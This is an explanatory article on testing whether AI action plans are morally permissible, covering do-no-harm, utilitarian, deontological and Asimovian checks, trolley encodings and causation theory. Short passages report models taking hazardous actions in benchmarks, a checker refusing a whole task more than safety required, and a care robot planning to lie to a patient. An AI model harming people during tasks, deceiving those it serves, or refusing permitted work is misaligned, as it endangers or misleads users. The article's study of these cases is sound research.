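# Moral permissibility of AI action plans and causal responsibility for harm

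## Plans, moral permissibility and causing harm

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. For example, a planning system might work out which truck should carry which package for a delivery firm, or how a household robot can get tea to the people who want it. Some plans that reach their goal also do harm, either along the way or in their outcome, so a system that acts among people needs a way to tell acceptable plans from unacceptable ones. A plan is *morally permissible* if the moral principle used to judge it does not forbid it. Several such principles depend on whether the agent caused the harm, so a test of permissibility often contains a theory of causation, explicitly or implicitly.

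*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) adapts principles that philosophers usually apply to single actions so that a program can apply them to a whole plan. Its version of "do no harm" compares a plan with copies that omit some of its actions.

### States, actions and events

The workshop version of *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2018) describes a robot that serves tea. Its world consists of four facts, each true or false: Bob wants tea, Alice wants tea, Bob has tea, and Alice has tea. A *state* specifies whether each fact is true at a given moment. In the initial state, all four are false. The *goal* requires only that Bob and Alice both have tea.

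An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Announcing tea has no preconditions, and its effect is that Bob and Alice both want tea. Serving Bob has the precondition that he wants tea and the effect that he has it, and the same goes for serving Alice. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. "Announce tea, serve Bob, serve Alice" is a plan, but "serve Bob, serve Alice" is not, because nobody wants tea in the initial state and so the robot cannot serve Bob.

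The world can also change through *exogenous events*, which happen at set times and are not actions of the agent. Suppose Bob leaves the house right after the second step, whatever the robot does, and the robot can serve him only at home. The robot now has to serve Bob before Alice, although either order worked before. Such events matter for moral judgment because much harm comes from processes that an agent starts or redirects and then leaves to run, such as a fire or a rolling vehicle.

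None of this has any moral content yet. In the framework of Lindner and colleagues, the modeller (whoever writes the problem description) gives each of the agent's actions and each fact a number, which is positive if it is morally good, zero if neutral and negative if bad. A *harmful fact* is a fact with a negative number. The planner does not check that the numbers are sensible. If the modeller forgets to give "Bob has a burnt hand" a negative number, a plan that burns Bob's hand will pass a test for harmful facts.

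For decades, programs called planners have found plans by searching through hand-written descriptions of this kind. Large language models can now produce plans too. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave both kinds of system 360 newly generated tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them and the best classical planner solved 234. A language model's plans are not guaranteed to work, so they checked every one with a separate validation program. A moral test can be applied at the same stage. It takes a finished plan as input, however the plan was produced, provided that someone has supplied the description of the actions, the events and their values.

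### Why one has to judge the plan as a whole

The simpler method of testing each action separately, and accepting the plan if every action passes, rejects some good plans and accepts some bad ones.

A robot that has to repair a boiler in winter must first switch it off, leaving the people in the house colder for an hour than they would otherwise have been. Anyone who judged that action only by the state right after it would forbid it, and the boiler would stay broken. Lindner and colleagues point out that, in utilitarian reasoning generally, an action that temporarily lowers welfare may be a necessary step towards a much larger gain, which one can see only by considering the plan's final state.

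Mixing bleach and ammonia illustrates the opposite error. A robot may clean a sink with either bleach or an ammonia cleaner, but using both produces toxic chloramine gases. These cause coughing, chest pain and shortness of breath, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*. In an example from *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a vision-language model (a model that takes in images as well as text) was shown a dirty sink with a bottle of each cleaner beside it. It interpreted an instruction to use the cleaners available as meaning all of them. A logic-based checker with a rule about ammonia near bleach rejected the task. Refusing the whole task was arguably more than safety required, since one cleaner would probably have been enough.

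A harmless instruction can lead to a harmful action because of the scene in which it is carried out. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) presents eleven laboratory and household tasks of this kind. In one, the robot should move a knife off the cutting board, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. Six models took the hazardous action in 14% of episodes when the task was a chat question about an imagined robot, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download); the three closed models showed no measurable increase.

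*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine language models recognise unsafe actions and make safe plans in simulated households with about twelve potential hazards per task. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99% of the unsafe actions when it saw them one at a time. It produced a safe and successful plan for only 78% of the tasks, and no other model reached 65%. Part of the gap arises because a safe plan must avoid every hazard. A planner that overlooks just under 1% of hazards, independently each time, avoids all twelve about nine times in ten, and it still has to finish the task. That does not seem to be enough to explain the whole drop.

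The same benchmark distinguishes dangers that arise while a plan is being carried out, such as a metal spoon in a running microwave, from those that remain afterwards, such as a stove burner left on. A test that checks only the final state will detect the burner but may miss the spoon. When Lindner and colleagues judge a plan by its consequences, they look at the final state and leave it to the modeller to carry forward a record of anything bad that happened earlier.

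### Permissible, causal, intended, blameworthy

Four questions about a plan that ends in harm are easy to confuse: whether the plan was permissible, whether it caused the harm, whether the agent intended the harm, and whether the agent is to blame.

An example from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* helps distinguish causing harm from intending it, being to blame for it and acting impermissibly. A doctor treats a patient with a drug, and the patient, who has high blood pressure, dies of a side effect that the doctor did not know about. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor did not intend it. Chockler and Halpern think that the doctor should perhaps escape blame, though they add that courts may care more about what the doctor should have known. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) returns to the example and has a lawyer argue that the side effect is well documented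 and that a competent doctor would have measured the patient's blood pressure. By that standard the doctor's blame is quite high, although the cause of death is the same. Whether the treatment was permissible depends on the moral principle applied. It was wrong under a principle that forbids causing any harm, but permissible under one that considers only the kind of act, since giving medicine is acceptable.

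The answers can differ in other combinations too. Someone who shoots at a neighbour and misses intends harm but causes none. A bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale may regret it, but according to the philosophy paper *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, his action is still impermissible, because judging a person's character is different from judging the action. In the Alt experiments, the models flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes. A person who had done so could not plead ignorance, but the percentage does not settle whether a language model can be to blame for anything.

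*Causal responsibility* means having helped cause an outcome, whether or not one deserves blame. *Moral responsibility* means being open to praise or blame for the outcome, which usually also requires knowledge or intention. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) follows the legal scholar Richard Wright in holding that the causal inquiry should be purely factual, without policy judgments.

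### Four moral principles

*Utilitarianism* requires the agent to choose the available option that leads to the best overall outcome. The choice depends only on how good the resulting state is, not on what the agent causes or intends.

Researchers in this field often use *deontology* narrowly, for the view that an act is permissible if the act itself is morally good or neutral, regardless of its consequences. Philosophers use the word more broadly, for any ethics based on duties and prohibitions.

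The *do-no-harm* principle forbids actions that cause harm, even for the sake of a greater good. An agent that does nothing always satisfies the principle.

The principle of *double effect* sometimes permits an agent to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The act itself must also be good or neutral, and the good end must be important enough to make up for the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, and warns that the principle does not excuse every harm an agent did not intend. For example, a doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stone pain cannot defend it by saying that the only aim was to relieve the pain.

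*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares utilitarian and deontic planners in a small rescue simulation. The user sends a vehicle to fetch a victim named John. The utilitarian agent notices Sheila on the way, crosses hazardous ground to pick her up, and misses John's deadline because of the delay. The deontic agent has a norm against entering hazardous ground, so it goes round and brings John back. This is a somewhat unfair picture of utilitarianism. The agent's rule compares the present state only with the state just after it has picked up Sheila, so it ignores any later death, which a utilitarian judging the whole plan would count.

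### The switch and the footbridge

The standard test cases are two stories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Judith Jarvis Thomson, who built on examples by Philippa Foot.

In the switch story, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In planning terms, the bystander has one available action, and the trolley's movement is an exogenous event.

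In the footbridge story, the trolley is again heading for five people, but there is no side track. A big man is standing on a bridge over the track. If someone pushes him off, his body will stop the trolley, killing him but saving the five.

In both cases one person dies and five are saved, yet many people think it permissible to throw the switch and wrong to push the man. Utilitarianism cannot explain the difference, since one death is better than five in both cases. Do-no-harm cannot either, because each act causes a death. Deontology separates the cases only if one has already decided that pushing a man off a bridge is bad in itself and that moving a lever is not. Under double effect, the cases differ because throwing the switch would save the five even if the side track were empty, whereas the plan on the footbridge works only through what happens to the man. This match with common opinion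 is weak evidence for the principle. Thomson herself later came to think that the bystander should not throw the switch.

### But for the act

Applying the do-no-harm principle requires a way to decide what an agent has caused. The crudest method compares the states before and after the plan and attributes every change to the agent. Sarmiento and colleagues give a trolley example in which this method fails. A hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley turns. Because that person was alive at the start and dead at the end, the method attributes the death to the agent at the switch, even though the hitman caused it.

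Under the *but-for test*, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The hitman's victim would have died even if the bystander had left the switch alone, so the bystander did not cause that death. In the ordinary switch story, the one person would have lived, so the bystander did cause the death. The test also deals well with the two cleaners. The gas would not have formed if either the bleach or the ammonia had been left out, so each is a but-for cause even though each is safe by itself. The but-for test is the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* attributes its appeal to our concern with whether a person's act made a difference.

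The but-for test fails when something else would have brought about the outcome anyway. In *preemption*, one event brings about an outcome that a second event would otherwise have brought about. Chockler and Halpern use the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so the but-for test gives the implausible result that Suzy's throw was not a cause.

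In *duplication*, two events occur together and each alone would have been enough to cause the harm. Sarmiento and colleagues imagine two factories that release wastewater into the same lake at the same time. Either release would have made the water too dirty for the local treatment plant, and a village loses its drinking water. If only one factory had released wastewater, the village would still have lost its water, so neither release is a but-for cause, and neither factory appears to have caused the harm.

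Theories of *actual causation*, which say what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, try to get such cases right. Courts have had to decide them without a settled theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American law holds both parties liable when two culpable people each do enough to produce the harm, but in cases of preemption it holds liable only the person whose act took effect. Under that rule, Billy is not liable for the bottle, even though he threw just as hard and just as straight.

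## Checking a finished plan against moral principles

Robots could apply a but-for test to single actions before anyone applied one to whole plans. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library for this, called HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". The modeller lists the available actions and their consequences, gives each a value, records what the agent intends, and writes an equation for each consequence. The switch story needs two equations: the one person dies if the bystander throws the switch, and the five die if the bystander does not. To find out whether an action caused a death, the program sets the action to "not done", recomputes the equations and checks whether the death still occurs.

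HERA treats doing nothing as an extra action that doesn't appear in any equation. Cancelling this action changes nothing, so it never counts as a cause. The distinction between causing a death and letting it happen is therefore built into the framework rather than worked out by the program.

HERA also does not represent time. Each option is a single action, so the modeller cannot describe a robot that does damage in its first step and repairs it in its third. The planning account of Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel removes this limit. Its journal version is *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2020).

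### The switch story as a planning task

In the 2019 version, Lindner and colleagues define a planning task as a tuple $\Pi = \langle V, A, s_0, s_\star \rangle$. $V$ is a set of variables, each with a finite list of possible values. A fact is a variable paired with one of its values, such as "lever = left". $A$ contains the agent's actions and the exogenous events. $s_0$ is the initial state, which gives every variable a value, and $s_\star$ is the goal.

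The encoding of the switch story has four variables. *Man*, the person on the side track, and *men*, the five on the main track, are each alive or dead. *Tram* is at the start, on the left track or on the right. *Lever* points left or right. At the beginning everyone is alive, the tram is at the start and the lever points right, towards the five. The goal is "men = alive".

The bystander has one action, *pull*, which has no precondition. Its conditional effects move the lever left if it points right, and right if it points left. An exogenous event, *advance*, moves the tram at time points 1 and 2. If the tram is at the start, it moves onto the track that the lever selects. If it is already on the right-hand track, the five die, and if it is on the left-hand track, the one man dies.

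At each step the agent acts first, and then any event that is due occurs. If the plan ends before the last event, the program fills the remaining steps with an *empty action*, written ε, which changes nothing. The final state of "pull" therefore comes after the tram has hit someone, although the bystander finished acting two steps earlier.

The function $u$ returns the number that the modeller has given to an action or a fact. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts:

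$$u(s) = \sum_{f \text{ holds in } s} u(f)$$

The five men together count +5 if they are alive and −5 if they are dead, and the one man counts +1 or −1. The act of pulling the lever and the positions of the lever and the tram all count zero.

If the bystander pulls, the lever moves left, the tram takes the left track at time 1, and the man dies at time 2. The final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If the bystander does nothing, the tram takes the right track and the five die, which gives 1 − 5 = −4. HERA calculates the same two values. Once the tram is on a track, pulling the lever can't divert it, so the bystander has only these two options.

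### Running a plan with parts missing

The no-harm test compares a plan with shortened versions of itself, but removing an action tends to make later ones impossible. If the tea robot leaves out its announcement, nobody wants tea, and the robot can no longer serve Bob or Alice. Under the ordinary rules, the remaining sequence is not executable and has no final state.

Lindner and colleagues therefore add a rule for these comparisons under which the program skips any action that has become inapplicable and continues with the rest. Without the announcement, the robot skips both servings and nobody has tea. An action that remains applicable may still do something different in the shortened plan, because its effects are conditional. If the robot leaves out the first of two pulls on a lever, the second pull moves the lever the opposite way to how it does in the full plan.

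When an action is inapplicable, the published formula for this rule leaves the state unchanged, so it wrongly skips any exogenous event due at that step. For example, a tram would stand still for that step because a bystander could not carry out an unrelated action. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at Freiburg supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, replaces the inapplicable action with the empty action, so the events still occur. The rule was almost certainly meant to work this way, since the no-harm test already uses empty actions for the steps it leaves out.

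### Four principles and their verdicts

Let $\pi = \langle a_0, \ldots, a_{n-1} \rangle$ be a plan and $s_n$ its final state.

The plan is permissible under the **deontological** principle if it contains no action that is bad in itself, meaning $u(a_i) \geq 0$ for every action $a_i$ in it. Pulling has the value zero, so it passes. Doing nothing also passes, and Lindner and colleagues say in the workshop version that they regard remaining inactive as neutral.

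The plan is permissible under the **utilitarian** principle if $u(s_n) \geq u(s')$ for every reachable state $s'$. Pulling passes because 4 is more than −4, and doing nothing fails. Lindner and colleagues count only the states that remain after the tram has finished moving as reachable. If they also counted the state before it moves, which is worth 6 because all six people are alive, pulling would fail too and no option would be permissible.

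Under the **do-no-harm** principle, a plan $\pi$ is permissible if every fact $f$ that holds in $s_n$ and has $u(f) < 0$ also holds in the final state of every plan $\pi'$ made by replacing some of the actions in $\pi$ with ε. In other words, the agent could not have prevented any of the final harms by leaving out some of its actions. Pulling fails because the man dies and would have lived if the bystander had not pulled. Doing nothing passes, although five people die, because it contains no action to leave out.

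When a plan contains a single action, only that action can be omitted, so the test is equivalent to the HERA version of the principle. Under that version, which Lindner and Möllney state in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, an action is permissible if it is not a but-for cause of any bad consequence.

For longer plans, the test needs to consider omitting every possible combination of actions. Suppose a gas valve is open when a robot arrives, and the robot closes it and later opens it again. Compared with doing nothing, the plan makes no difference, because gas escapes either way. But if the robot had omitted only the second action, the valve would have stayed closed, so the plan fails the test. Omitting one action at a time isn't enough either. If a robot leaves two taps running and either alone would flood the kitchen, only omitting both actions prevents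 the flood. Whether such a test identifies what caused a harm is a separate question.

The **Asimovian** principle is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. A plan is permissible if every alternative plan would also end with each of the harmful facts in its final state. The bystander therefore has no permissible option, because doing nothing would have kept the one man alive and pulling would have kept the five alive.

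The term "alternative plan" has to cover action sequences that miss the goal. In the switch story, the goal is to save the five, and doing nothing does not achieve it. If only sequences that reach the goal counted, pulling the switch would have no alternative that spares the man, so it would pass. The rest of the 2019 paper supports the wider reading, because its procedure for checking the Asimovian principle drops the original goal and looks for any sequence that avoids the harm.

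The footbridge encoding is shorter. *Push* requires the big man to be on the bridge, and it leaves him dead on the track. At time 1, the five die if he is still on the bridge. The deaths and survivals have the same values as before, but the action *push* itself has value −1. The sums are again 4 for acting and −4 for doing nothing.

| Principle | Pull the switch | Leave the switch | Push the man | Leave the man |
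|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permissible | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Utilitarian | permissible | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |

Only the deontological row differs between pulling and pushing, because it assigns −1 to *push*. The size of the numbers affects only the utilitarian verdict. If there were five thousand people on the main track, the do-no-harm and Asimovian verdicts would stay the same, since both principles use only the sign of a fact's value. Lindner and colleagues also define a principle that permits harm as a side effect but not as a means, and a version of double effect based on it. Both distinguish the two stories by their causal structure.

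### Every Asimovian-permissible plan passes the no-harm test

The Asimovian principle is stricter than the no-harm test, because every plan it permits also passes that test. If the final state of a permitted plan contains no harmful fact, the plan passes the no-harm test. If it does contain a harmful fact, the Asimovian principle permits the plan only if every alternative sequence also ends with that fact. Shortening the plan in any way, with an empty action wherever the skip rule applies, gives a sequence that the agent could have carried out. This sequence is therefore one of the alternatives, so it also ends with the harmful fact. Since this holds for every harmful fact and every way of shortening the plan, the plan passes the no-harm test.

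The converse is false. Leaving the switch alone passes the no-harm test and fails the Asimovian one.

The proof depends on Benninger's reading of the skip rule. Suppose a storm will flood a cellar at the second step whatever the robot does, and the robot plans to fetch a ladder and then climb it. No sequence of actions prevents the flood, so the plan is Asimovian-permissible. If the robot leaves out the fetching, it cannot climb. The formula as published then removes the flood along with the climbing, so the cellar stays dry in the shortened plan and the original plan fails the no-harm test. Benninger's reading puts an empty action in place of the climbing, so the flood still happens and the theorem holds.

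### How hard the checks are

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the work grows with the length of the input, in the worst case. A question is solvable in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. *NP* is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku is such a proof, because it is quick to check even though it may be hard to find. *Co-NP* is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. *PSPACE* contains every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

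A question is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one complete question would therefore give a fast method for the whole class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any co-NP-complete or PSPACE-complete question, and most specialists believe none exists.

The deontological check takes polynomial time. The program goes through the plan once and looks up the value of each action.

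The do-no-harm check is co-NP-complete. It is in co-NP because, if a plan fails, naming a harmful fact and the actions to leave out is enough to prove it. The program then runs the full plan and the shortened one and compares the results. No equally short proof that a plan passes is known. The obvious method is to try every shortened version, and a plan with $n$ actions has $2^n - 1$ of them. That is 1,023 versions for ten actions and about $10^{15}$ for fifty, which would take about 36 years to check at a million per second.

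To show that no better method is likely to avoid this, Lindner and colleagues translate an NP-complete puzzle, *3SAT*, into a question about a plan. The puzzle consists of variables $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, each either true or false, and clauses. Each clause lists three variables or negated variables and is satisfied if at least one of the three is true. The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause.

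The planning task has a variable $v_i$ for each variable of the puzzle, a variable $c_j$ for each clause, and two more, $g$ and $b$. All of them start false. The goal is to make $g$ true, and the only fact with a non-zero value is "$b$ is false", which counts −1. None of the actions has a precondition:

- $V_i$ makes $v_i$ true.
- $C_j$ makes $c_j$ true if the present values of the $v_i$ satisfy clause $j$.
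- $G$ makes $g$ true, and also makes $b$ true if every $c_j$ is true.
- $B$ makes $b$ false.

The plan $\langle V_1, \ldots, V_n, C_1, \ldots, C_m, G, B \rangle$ reaches its goal but ends with $b$ false, which is the harm. To avoid the harm, a shortened version must leave out $B$ and have $G$ make $b$ true, which happens only if every clause is satisfied when $G$ is executed. Keeping $V_i$ amounts to setting $x_i$ to true, and leaving it out to setting $x_i$ to false. So some shortened version avoids the harm exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

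For the clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or not $x_3$", the full plan makes all three variables true. This satisfies the first clause but violates the second, so $G$ leaves $b$ false. Leaving out $B$ alone does not change this. Leaving out $V_1$ alone satisfies both clauses, so $G$ makes $b$ true, but $B$ then makes it false again. Leaving out both $V_1$ and $B$ results in $b$ being true, so the harm was avoidable and the plan is impermissible.

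A fast no-harm test would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. This makes deciding whether a plan is impermissible NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so deciding whether it is permissible is co-NP-hard.

In this construction, both the 2018 and 2019 texts have $G$ make $b$ false where it should make $b$ true. Taken literally, no action could make $b$ true, so the harm would be unavoidable and the plan would pass for every puzzle. The last line of the proof also calls *impermissibility* co-NP-hard, where it should be NP-hard. With these two corrections, the proof establishes the theorem.

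The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still. The no-harm test involves only parts of the given plan, whereas these two checks require comparing the plan with everything the agent could have done instead. A better alternative may be far longer than the plan itself, so writing it out may not give a short proof. For example, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. A computer can still explore the alternatives in limited memory, because it needs to store only the current state and a step count.

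The proof of the other half of the utilitarian result, PSPACE-hardness, starts with any planning problem and adds two variables, $g_1$ and $g_2$, each worth 1 when true. One new action makes $g_1$ true at any time. Another makes $g_2$ true, but only once the agent has reached the goal of the original problem. The new goal is $g_1$, and a one-step plan achieves it, ending in a state worth 1. A state worth 2 is reachable exactly when the original problem has a solution, so judging whether the one-step plan is permissible requires deciding whether the original problem is solvable, which is PSPACE-complete.

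The Asimovian proof is similar. Give the value −1 to the fact that some goal is unmet, and ask whether doing nothing is permissible. If the goal does not hold already, doing nothing is impermissible exactly when some plan would achieve it. (The published proof first states this the wrong way round and then gets it right in its last sentence.)

These results concern the worst case. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete too, yet the best planners in the comparison by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp solved most of their tasks. The no-harm test can often finish early. Benninger's program stops immediately if the final state contains no harmful fact. When it validates a finished plan, it also stops as soon as it finds a shortened version that avoids a harm. It has to check every version only when the plan ends in harm and no shortened version avoids any of that harm.

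Changing the definition of causing harm can also make the test faster. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) counts a harmful fact as caused if it holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. A program can check this in one pass. But the paper's formalism has no exogenous events, and its version of *pull* has the man's death as a direct effect. In the 2019 encoding, pulling only moves a lever, and the tram's movement kills the man. Applied to that encoding, the faster test would permit the bystander to pull.

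### Giving reasons for a verdict

Because each principle is a logical formula, a program can also work out which parts of it decided the verdict. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one is enough to make it impermissible under the deontological principle, so removing only one would still leave it impermissible. Lindner and Möllney distinguish *sufficient* reasons, which settle the verdict by themselves, from *necessary* reasons, without which the verdict would have been different.

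*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic et al., 2020) uses this kind of check to compare two plans. A care robot wants an old man to exercise, and it can either beg him or lie that it will be decommissioned if his health does not improve. If the robot plans to lie and a user asks about begging instead, the system builds the begging plan too and reports that lying is bad but begging is not.

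In 2022, Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 245 who took between 3 and 30 minutes. Each participant read the switch story and a robot's verdict on it, with a reason drawn from one of three principles, and then predicted the robot's verdict on the footbridge story. Participants given the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than did those given the deontological or do-no-harm reason. Adding the verdict on the alternative action made no statistically significant difference.

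So the participants did use the explanations, but the deontological one gave them only the premise that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. To predict that the robot would object to pushing a man off a bridge, they had to add the premise that pushing him *is* inherently bad. Most people can do that without being told, whereas a planner has only the number that the modeller entered.

### What the modeller decides

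Lindner and Möllney concede that, according to many textbooks, deontology forbids pulling the lever. They can reproduce that verdict by giving *pull* a negative value, which they think makes sense for someone who sees pulling the lever and causing the man's death as the same act. The deontological check therefore cannot settle whether pulling is wrong, because its user must first decide the moral value of pulling.

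Where the modeller places a negative value can matter as much as its size. In the HERA paper's version of the lying robot case, a Mr Smith believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthy. The paper offers two ways to record what is wrong with lying, assigning −1 either to Mr Smith's false belief or to the act of lying. If the −1 is assigned to the false belief, the deontological principle permits the lie, but the no-harm test forbids it because without the lie there would be no false belief. If the −1 is assigned to the act, the deontological principle forbids the lie because the act is now bad in itself, but the no-harm test permits it because the false belief no longer counts as a harm in the final state.

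The choice of facts has a similar effect. Suppose the modeller of the switch story replaces the separate deaths with a single harmful fact, "someone has died". That fact holds at the end whether or not the bystander pulls. Leaving out the pull no longer removes any harm, so pulling passes the no-harm test. Both options also pass the Asimovian test. The man's death on the side track counts against pulling under the no-harm test only if the description lists it as a separate fact.

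Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel list having to build such models by hand as a limitation of HERA, and they suggest that a robot could learn some of the values. Their robot does not know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, so it starts with four equally likely models. It assumes that people praise good things with probability 0.8 and bad things with probability 0.2, and that these probabilities are reversed for condemnation. At first, it believes to degree 0.5 that utilitarianism permits killing three people rather than baking a cake. Seeing someone praise a cake does not change this, because the deaths outweigh the cake in every model, but seeing someone condemn a death lowers it to 0.2. Learning values this way moves the difficulty to choosing which people the robot watches. It also leaves open which principle to apply to the values, a problem that Kolker, Dennis and colleagues address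 in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* for cases where moral theories conflict.

The modeller also decides how much of the plan's history counts. All the principles except the deontological one depend only on the final state, so a harm that the agent repairs before the end counts against the plan only if the modeller adds a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

Such a fact can make the no-harm test very strict. In the earlier example, the robot has to switch off the heating to repair the boiler. Its plan passes if judged by its final state, with the boiler working and the house warm. But if the permanent fact "the house has been cold" is added and valued at −1, the plan fails, because that fact would be false if the robot had not switched off the heating. The no-harm test does not weigh the cold hour against the repaired boiler. A utilitarian check would, provided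 the modeller has also given the repair a value.

The program simulates nothing after the last exogenous event. If a modeller of the switch story schedules *advance* for time 1 but forgets time 2, the simulation ends after the tram has turned onto one of the tracks but before the tram reaches anyone. All six people are then alive in the final state, and pulling the switch is permissible under all four principles.

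## Does the no-harm test track who caused the harm?

The no-harm test is closely related to the but-for test because it depends on what would happen if the agent left actions out. The but-for test fails in cases of duplication and preemption. The no-harm test works for duplication as long as one agent performs both actions, but it still fails for preemption.

### Four small plans

Each of the following plans involves one harmful fact, worth −1, and everything else counts zero. The goals play no part in the test.

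**Two poisons.** An agent puts arsenic and then cyanide into a cup. Either dose is enough to kill. At time 2, the victim drinks from the cup, which is an exogenous event. The harmful fact is that the victim is dead.

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, takes the **Shooting Match** case from the philosopher Fiona Woollard. Adam and Barney are enemies of Victor. Barney is about to shoot Victor, and a bullet-proof, sound-proof shield prevents Adam from stopping Barney or talking him out of it. Adam wants to be the one who kills Victor, so he shoots first. Since Adam can't influence Barney, Barney's shot is an exogenous event in Adam's planning task. It kills Victor at time 2 if he is still alive.

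In the spoiled medicine case, a patient is ill, and the medicine in the cupboard would cure him. The agent spoils the medicine and then gives it to him. The harmful fact is that he is ill.

**Injure and heal.** The agent cuts someone's hand and then heals it completely. The harmful fact is that the hand is injured.

| Plan | Actions left out | State after step 1 | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisons | none | arsenic in cup, alive | both poisons in cup, dead |
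| Two poisons | arsenic | cup clean, alive | cyanide in cup, dead |
| Two poisons | cyanide | arsenic in cup, alive | arsenic in cup, dead |
| Two poisons | both | cup clean, alive | cup clean, alive |
| Shooting Match | none | dead | dead |
| Shooting Match | Adam's shot | alive | dead |
| Spoiled medicine | none | ill, medicine spoiled | ill |
| Spoiled medicine | spoiling | ill, medicine good | well |
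| Spoiled medicine | giving | ill, medicine spoiled | ill |
| Spoiled medicine | both | ill, medicine good | ill |
| Injure and heal | none | injured | healthy |
| Injure and heal | injuring | healthy | healthy |
| Injure and heal | healing | injured | injured |
| Injure and heal | both | healthy | healthy |

The two-poisons plan fails the test because leaving out both doses saves the victim, but this verdict depends on both doses coming from the same agent. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, gives the example of five people stabbing Julius Caesar at the same moment. If any one of them had held back, Caesar would still have died. In each assassin's planning task, the other four stabbings are exogenous events that he can't leave out, so all five plans pass.

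Adam's plan in Shooting Match passes as well, although he has murdered Victor. It would pass even if the two shots were far apart, because the program runs every plan up to the last scheduled event. If the modeller adds an event in which Victor dies of old age sixty years later, Adam's plan passes even without Barney.

The spoiled-medicine plan fails the no-harm test because the patient would be cured if the agent left out only the spoiling. But the patient would have been just as ill if the agent had done nothing at all. Lindner and colleagues contrast their principle with an earlier one by Weld and Etzioni (1994), which permits a harm in the final state if it already held in the initial state, and so would permit this plan. Measuring harm against a default action, as *Counterfactual harm* (2022) does, would also show no harm if the default were to do nothing. The no-harm test is stricter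 than both, but an agent can easily get round it by spoiling the medicine and never handing it over. That plan passes because leaving out the spoiling would no longer cure the patient.

The injure-and-heal plan passes because its final state contains no harmful fact. Lindner and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition.

### Holding part of the world fixed

Checking whether these verdicts match the causal facts requires a theory of actual causation. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the most influential one, publishing versions in 2001 and 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

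The definition uses a structural causal model, $M$, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that says how it depends on the others. A *context*, $u$, fixes whatever comes from outside the model. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation, sets it to a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it. Let $X$ be one or more variables with the actual values $x$, and let $\varphi$ be the outcome. Then $X = x$ is an *actual cause* of $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

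1. **AC1.** $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
2. **AC2.** There are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a (possibly empty) set $W$ of other variables with actual values $w$, such that $\varphi$ would not have happened if $X$ had been set to $x'$ while $W$ was held at $w$:

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$$

3. **AC3.** No smaller part of $X$ satisfies AC2.

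AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together also count as a cause.

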